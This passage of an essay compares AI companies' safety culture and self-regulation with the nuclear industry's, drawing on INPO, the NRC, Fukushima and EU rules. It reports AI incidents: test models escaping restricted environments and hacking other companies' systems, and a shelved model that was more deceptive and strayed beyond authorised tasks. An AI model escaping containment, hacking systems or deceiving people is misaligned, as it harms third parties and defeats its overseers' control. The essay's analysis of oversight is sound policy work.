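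Hausman's explanation is that an outage costs a competitive plant a lot of profit, so its owner has a strong reason to maintain it well. She cautions that the data cannot directly show the risk of a catastrophe, and that a plant about to close may skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect. This incentive also depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and she warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules.

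Rivalry alone does not have to ruin safety. What the rivals compete on matters more. A reactor's owner earns more by running it steadily for years and gains no customers by producing electricity sooner than the plant next door, but an AI developer can gain customers by releasing a better model a month before its rivals. Safety and usefulness sometimes go together in AI too, since customers don't want an agent that breaks into the wrong system. But the two can also conflict, as they seem to have done when Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5.

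### Pressure at OpenAI

In July 2026, an OpenAI test model escaped its restricted environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argued in the university's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to add safety controls voluntarily. Researchers made a similar complaint to Huo (2026) for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR.

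The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before OpenAI's models went rogue, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages. The employees were able to reach the top of the company, but the executives put the release date first. Under INSAG-4, the executives would have had to find out whether the monitoring was adequate before they discussed the schedule.

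David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and, by his own account, oversaw safety reports for 12 product launches. He resigned in October and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic*. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson's central argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

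Trial and error works well when each error is small enough to survive and learn from. The nuclear industry tries to learn from minor errors, such as a missing work order, because a meltdown would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. Robinson wants AI companies to plan carefully and use several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. He did not blame his colleagues' attitudes. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called them smart and hard-working but said that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

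OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address the failures Robinson described, but not his objection to the pace. His essay is one former employee's view of one company, but the emails reported by *The New York Times* fit his description.

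Robinson also says he led the drafting of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. After the Hugging Face attack, safety experts told Nolan that the policy might already have required a temporary halt (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, 2026). OpenAI wrote its own limits and largely decides whether it has reached them, whereas a nuclear plant operator who breaches a written operating limit can expect the NRC to notice.

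Leading developers have written safety policies that take competitors' behavior into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Similarly, under the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic might lower its protections if a rival created a serious danger without equivalent ones, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

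These clauses have a reasonable justification. If a careless company has already released a dangerous model, a careful one may achieve little by holding back, and may lose the customers and influence it needs to improve the industry's standards. But each company would judge its rivals' safeguards while having a commercial interest in finding them weak. Several companies could lower their standards in turn, each citing the one before it. Under INSAG-4, a nuclear plant's duty to put safety first does not depend on how the neighbouring plant behaves.

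### A model that OpenAI did not release

The best evidence of restraint also comes from OpenAI. In late September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

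OpenAI had a finished model and a planned date, and it gave up the release because of a safety result, which is the kind of decision INSAG-4 calls for. A company that cared only about speed would have found a reason to dismiss the result. The decision suggests that a company can keep to its internal standards under commercial pressure without an order from a regulator.

But the circumstances made restraint easier than usual. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny over its rogue models, so releasing another badly behaved one would have been bad for business as well as unsafe. The wait was also fairly short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A harder test would be a delay of many months, with little public scrutiny, while a rival took the lead. Davis-Besse's owner faced a much smaller sacrifice in 2001, shutting the plant down a few months earlier, and still fought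 for the later date.

### Are AI companies hostages of one another?

Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another", and that they should regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. He also considers government regulation essential. The comparison with the nuclear industry conflates two kinds of dependence that push companies in opposite directions.

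An accident at one nuclear plant harms every operator, so each has a reason to restrain a careless one. Bhardwaj also describes a pressure on AI companies to keep up with one another. If one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, and if it releases a dangerous model without safeguards, others may take this as permission to do the same. AI companies have reasons both to restrain a careless rival and to copy it, and whether safety can come first depends on which are stronger.

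Events in September 2026 suggest that fear of a shared loss had grown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday, even if it meant less growth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the tradeoff would be worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). That is a concern for the whole industry's reputation, much like the one that led to INPO. But AI developers don't have to pay for a rival's accident the way nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. An AI company might even gain customers when a rival's model misbehaves, if the public blames the rival and not AI in general.

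Even companies that want to restrain one another may have no lawful way to do it. A group of competitors that punishes a member for releasing a product too early looks a lot like a cartel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an exemption from US antitrust law, which bars agreements that restrict competition, so that developers could coordinate (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Nine days after the September statements, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse and propose ways to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

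Suspicion of a slowdown agreed among the leading developers is understandable, since it could also protect them from cheaper or newer competitors. Nuclear utilities had less of this problem when they founded INPO. They mostly served separate areas and did not compete for customers, so they could share their mistakes without giving a rival an advantage.

AI developers share some safety information. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to do so, initially among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists three categories of information the agreement covers: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause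 large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law and reports that it has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples.

This is useful for the same reason that nuclear plants benefit from reading about one another's faults. In the worked example, however, peers had to know that a firm was about to release a risky product, and then had to make the release unprofitable. Information shared under the Forum's categories might reveal a dangerous capability, but the categories do not cover a company's release plans or how rushed its testing is. The Forum does not describe any inspections of members or any penalties. SpaceXAI, one of the four developers that endorsed a slower pace, is not among the six companies in the initial arrangement.

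Insurance also gives nuclear operators leverage over one another. Camacho reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, so a plant that ignores its peers may face higher premiums or lose coverage. A law could give AI developers a similar reason to watch one another by making them all help pay after a serious accident. Legislators would first have to decide what counts as an accident, and each developer would need a lawful way to find out how carefully the others were working.

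## Can good culture inside companies replace outside regulation?

The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island wanted strict rules from the regulator, but it also told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. That December, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so, which gave them a lawful way to check on one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first in-depth account of the changes that followed, presented them as a surprising success for self-regulation. It is hard to find a better precedent for the idea that a company-run body could replace a regulator for AI.

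### How INPO inspects a plant

After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, an INPO inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO inspected each site every two years, and each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. The team looked at maintenance, training and safety culture, and watched control room crews work through simulator exercises. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to settle for meeting a list of requirements. It also matched industry salaries so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they were judging.

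INPO gave its results to the people who could act on them. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Executives sometimes lent staff to a struggling competitor.

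In April 2026 Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh was defending cuts to the NRC's own inspections, which gave him a reason to praise INPO, but a former NRC official gave Camacho much the same account. The industry's record also improved a great deal after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns, and the Deepwater Horizon commission gave INPO part of the credit. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

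Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, argues that INPO's inspectors were experienced operators who knew where to look, whereas the NRC's were inept. But Devanney also concedes that a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary mostly in name.

### What happened when a plant resisted

INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over utilities (GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). INPO's hardest case was Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate, so it sent more inspectors, held more meetings and wrote sterner letters.

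The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down on 31 March 1987, a date given by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). INPO's concerns had prompted the order. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel INPO had convened condemned it as seriously flawed. The company's president resigned in February 1988, after a report in which INPO called the plant an embarrassment to the industry.

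INPO was better than the NRC at finding the problem, but it pressed the company for more than two years without getting the plant fixed. It needed the NRC to shut the plant down. Ten months after the NRC's order, the company's president had left. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites Rees's history for a blunter account of what appears to be the same case, in which INPO got two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

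Trout also cites research co-written by Rees, which argues that a constant threat of more regulation helps sustain self-regulation. Executives who expect the government to step in have a reason to discipline a careless colleague first. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, adds financial pressure through its premiums. It also requires members to either belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, though nobody had tried to show equivalent oversight when the Deepwater Horizon commission published its report.

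Sharing the financial risk was not enough to create this system. In 1975 Congress made operators share the cost of any major accident, but Trout notes that they set up no effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. An AI law that made developers jointly liable might likewise change little until they first had to make a large payout.

Even with all this support, INPO has missed serious decline. Lochbaum (2008) observed that INPO's standards are stricter than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the NRC's rules must already have fallen below INPO's. If INPO could reliably enforce its standards, it would correct such plants before they broke the NRC's rules. Lochbaum cites cases where this did not happen, including outages of more than a year at Davis-Besse and at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan.

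Other industries have tried self-regulation with less backing. Chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports Andrew King's finding that, once the programme had begun, an accident at one company hurt other companies' share prices less. In other research, King found that members did not improve their safety performance. The programme had reassured investors without making the plants safer, and any AI industry body that the public comes to trust could likewise reassure people without improving safety.

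Offshore oil drilling allows a rough comparison of similar companies under different regulators. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The Deepwater Horizon commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation. The figures can't separate the two, but they suggest that a company's safety culture can differ between the places it operates.

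The US government had based many of its drilling rules on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that these standards had fallen to a level almost any operator could meet. INPO, by contrast, aimed above the legal minimum. An AI industry body that both writes safety standards and lobbies against regulation would have the same conflict of interest.

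### Regulators can have a bad safety culture too

Japan had a nuclear regulator in 2011, but it didn't prevent the Fukushima accident. The Japanese parliament's independent investigation reported in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave no specific instructions to fix it. A regulatory body also told operators they did not have to plan for a prolonged loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification.

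Japan's main nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. INSAG-4 puts law at the highest level of safety culture and asks governments to protect regulators from conflicts of interest, which Japan had not done. The regulator's officials could inspect plants and issue orders, but they had little reason to use those powers against an industry their own ministry wanted to expand.

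The NRC is more independent, but it too has faced criticism of its internal culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) acknowledged that the agency had restored a good safety culture at several troubled plants, but argued that conditions inside the NRC were as bad as they had been at those plants, or worse, and that NRC managers dismissed signs that staff were afraid to raise problems. The Union is a longstanding critic of the agency, but the charge deserves attention because regulators need the same questioning attitude they expect from operators.

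Someone also has to watch the regulator. The NRC's inspector general did this after Davis-Besse, criticising the agency's decision to let the plant run. In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (July 2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, recommended streamlining the inspector general's office and the offices that handle research and investigations. That could remove waste, but it could also weaken the people who check whether the NRC is too lenient.

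### The NRC bets on the industry's culture

The NRC is now testing how far a regulator can rely on good culture inside companies. Camacho reports that Nieh has justified many of the agency's plans, including cuts to plant inspections, by arguing that the industry's safety culture is extremely robust.

This has a precedent on a much smaller scale. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of how plants were managed from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO had begun to do similar but more comprehensive evaluations. The NRC kept its other inspections, about 6,000 a year, whereas the 2026 cuts affect routine inspections. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own.

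Relying more on INPO also moves knowledge about safety out of public view. INPO keeps its reports private, and its officials told GAO that publishing them would make plant staff less candid and shift their focus from seeking excellence to defending themselves against criticism. They have a point, since people admit mistakes more readily in private. But GAO found about a dozen cases over two years in which the NRC had not published a warning because INPO had already alerted the industry. The public might not have learned about those problems. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings regardless.

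The nuclear industry whose culture Nieh praised is also changing. Dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor, and most have never built a reactor. As of April 2026, Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors that had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

The others had various reasons. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions, and that the company could not fully commit until it understood how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026, while Deep Fission and Last Energy said joining was possible. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, said newcomers are more likely to regard INPO as red tape because they haven't yet seen it make a plant more reliable.

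INPO's supplier programme had 11 members, and INPO was in talks with a dozen other companies. Many of the newcomers are years from generating electricity, so the low number may partly reflect timing. Still, Aalo said it was waiting for the regulator's rules before deciding how far to commit to the voluntary ones, which undermines the idea that a voluntary body can take over what a regulator stops doing.

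### When caution costs too much

The British government has the opposite complaint about nuclear culture. In an open letter, the Chancellor, the country's finance minister, asked regulators and company leaders to deal with "excessive risk aversion", too much attachment to procedure, and reluctance to challenge established ways of working, according to a November statement by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026) reproduces the statement.

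Industry leaders largely agreed. They replied that without urgent reform Britain risked an energy gap, weaker defences and rising costs. They promised to remove duplicated safety processes and replace large periodic reviews with continuous checks. The regulator leads the forum of chief executives that will share examples of successful change. Such cooperation may cut pointless work, but Fukushima is a reason to keep some distance between a regulator and the companies it oversees.

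The Chancellor's criticism only partly counts against safety culture. INSAG-4 also warned against applying good practices mechanically, and people reluctant to challenge established methods lack a questioning attitude. Excessive caution is the harder problem. If extra checks delay a reactor that would have replaced a coal plant, people keep breathing the coal plant's smoke. Delaying a useful AI model can also harm people, some of whom never learn that it could have helped them.

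RAND, a US research organisation, compared seven American systems for enforcing security rules, including the nuclear industry's, to find lessons for AI. It doubted that AI companies' voluntary commitments were adequate in a competitive market, but also warned that overly strict security requirements could hold back innovation, shut out small firms and harm US competitiveness. AI developers therefore have good reason to adopt nuclear habits selectively and apply the strictest checks to the few decisions that could lead to a catastrophe.

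### Who can make an AI developer comply?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, rests on voluntary commitments, so a company that fell short would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They have to hire the auditors before they know the minimum standards for their internal controls, which are due a month later.

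Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

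These arrangements address a problem raised in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which argues that many AI developers disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims. They go further than INPO in one respect, since INPO's reports stay private. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners act for public authorities that can penalise a bank. METR couldn't order a shutdown even if it found an AI equivalent of Peach Bottom. Its influence depends on what it publishes and on whether the company, its customers or a government responds.

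The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But unlike a nuclear operator, which needs a licence before it can start a reactor, a developer can release a model without the Commission's permission.

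These powers may soon be tested for the first time. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web in October. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to punish developers for some of the most alarming incidents of 2026, even though it can punish them for models on the market.

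European rules also address culture directly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign its safety chapter to promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who report concerns. It also suggests anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to speak up, similar to those at US nuclear plants.

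Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show they meet the Act's binding duties. This ties culture more closely to enforceable law than the NRC's policy statement does. Even so, companies can easily set up a survey and a reporting channel, and a regulator would have to find out whether managers act on what they hear.

### What voluntary bodies can and can't do

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary industry initiatives can apply AI companies' expertise and resources to new risks without burdening firms excessively. Their argument is most convincing where companies know more than any official, as they do about ways to get around their models' safeguards. But Simpson and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they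 don't treat voluntary initiatives as a complete answer.

An industry body is also well suited to setting common technical standards. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that developers' systems differ so much that legislators would struggle to write one technical rule for them all, while the companies could agree on one among themselves. But it also argues that certifying a company's compliance means little without the backing of an independent body, which an industry that only regulates itself lacks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough for the most capable models, but could build the methods and institutions that formal regulation would need.

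David Manheim argued in 2023 that rules without a supporting culture turn into box-ticking. A company could hire its auditor by 31 December, hand over a thick file and carry on as before. INPO's inspectors try to avoid this by watching how people work, which takes time and expertise that a new regulator may not have.

*Unsafe at any AUC* agrees that paperwork can become a ritual, and adds that efforts to build a safety culture can too. For example, an organisation can appoint an official critic and still ignore the criticism. Engineers at a NASA contractor repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, but managers at the contractor and at NASA were under pressure and went ahead. The paper argues that an organisation has to agree beforehand that certain warnings will be binding, because permission to object is not enough.

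Technology companies already regulate themselves in one area, the reliability of online services. Many large services have an "error budget", a limit on how much the service may fail over a given period. Once a service exceeds the limit, engineers can hold back new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so has consequences, including a formal review afterwards. The method works because an unreliable service loses money and customers, so the company has its own long-term reason to respect the limit.

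AI developers could set similar limits for safety, such as a rule that nobody may test a new model until its monitoring works. But an error budget protects the company's own service, while a dangerous model may mostly harm other people. *Unsafe at any AUC* concludes that where safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, pressure has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

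Trout suggests that a government could combine outside pressure with the industry's expertise by requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer would have a reason to inspect its members, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund. The AI companies already have their own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO, and that competition and antitrust law stand in its way. With the government's approval, the insurer could also protect its members' cooperation on safety from antitrust claims.

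Trout estimates that commercial insurance can cover at most about $20 billion for one company. The insurer would therefore have little financial reason to prevent losses beyond what its policies cover, and the public would still need a regulator to guard against them.
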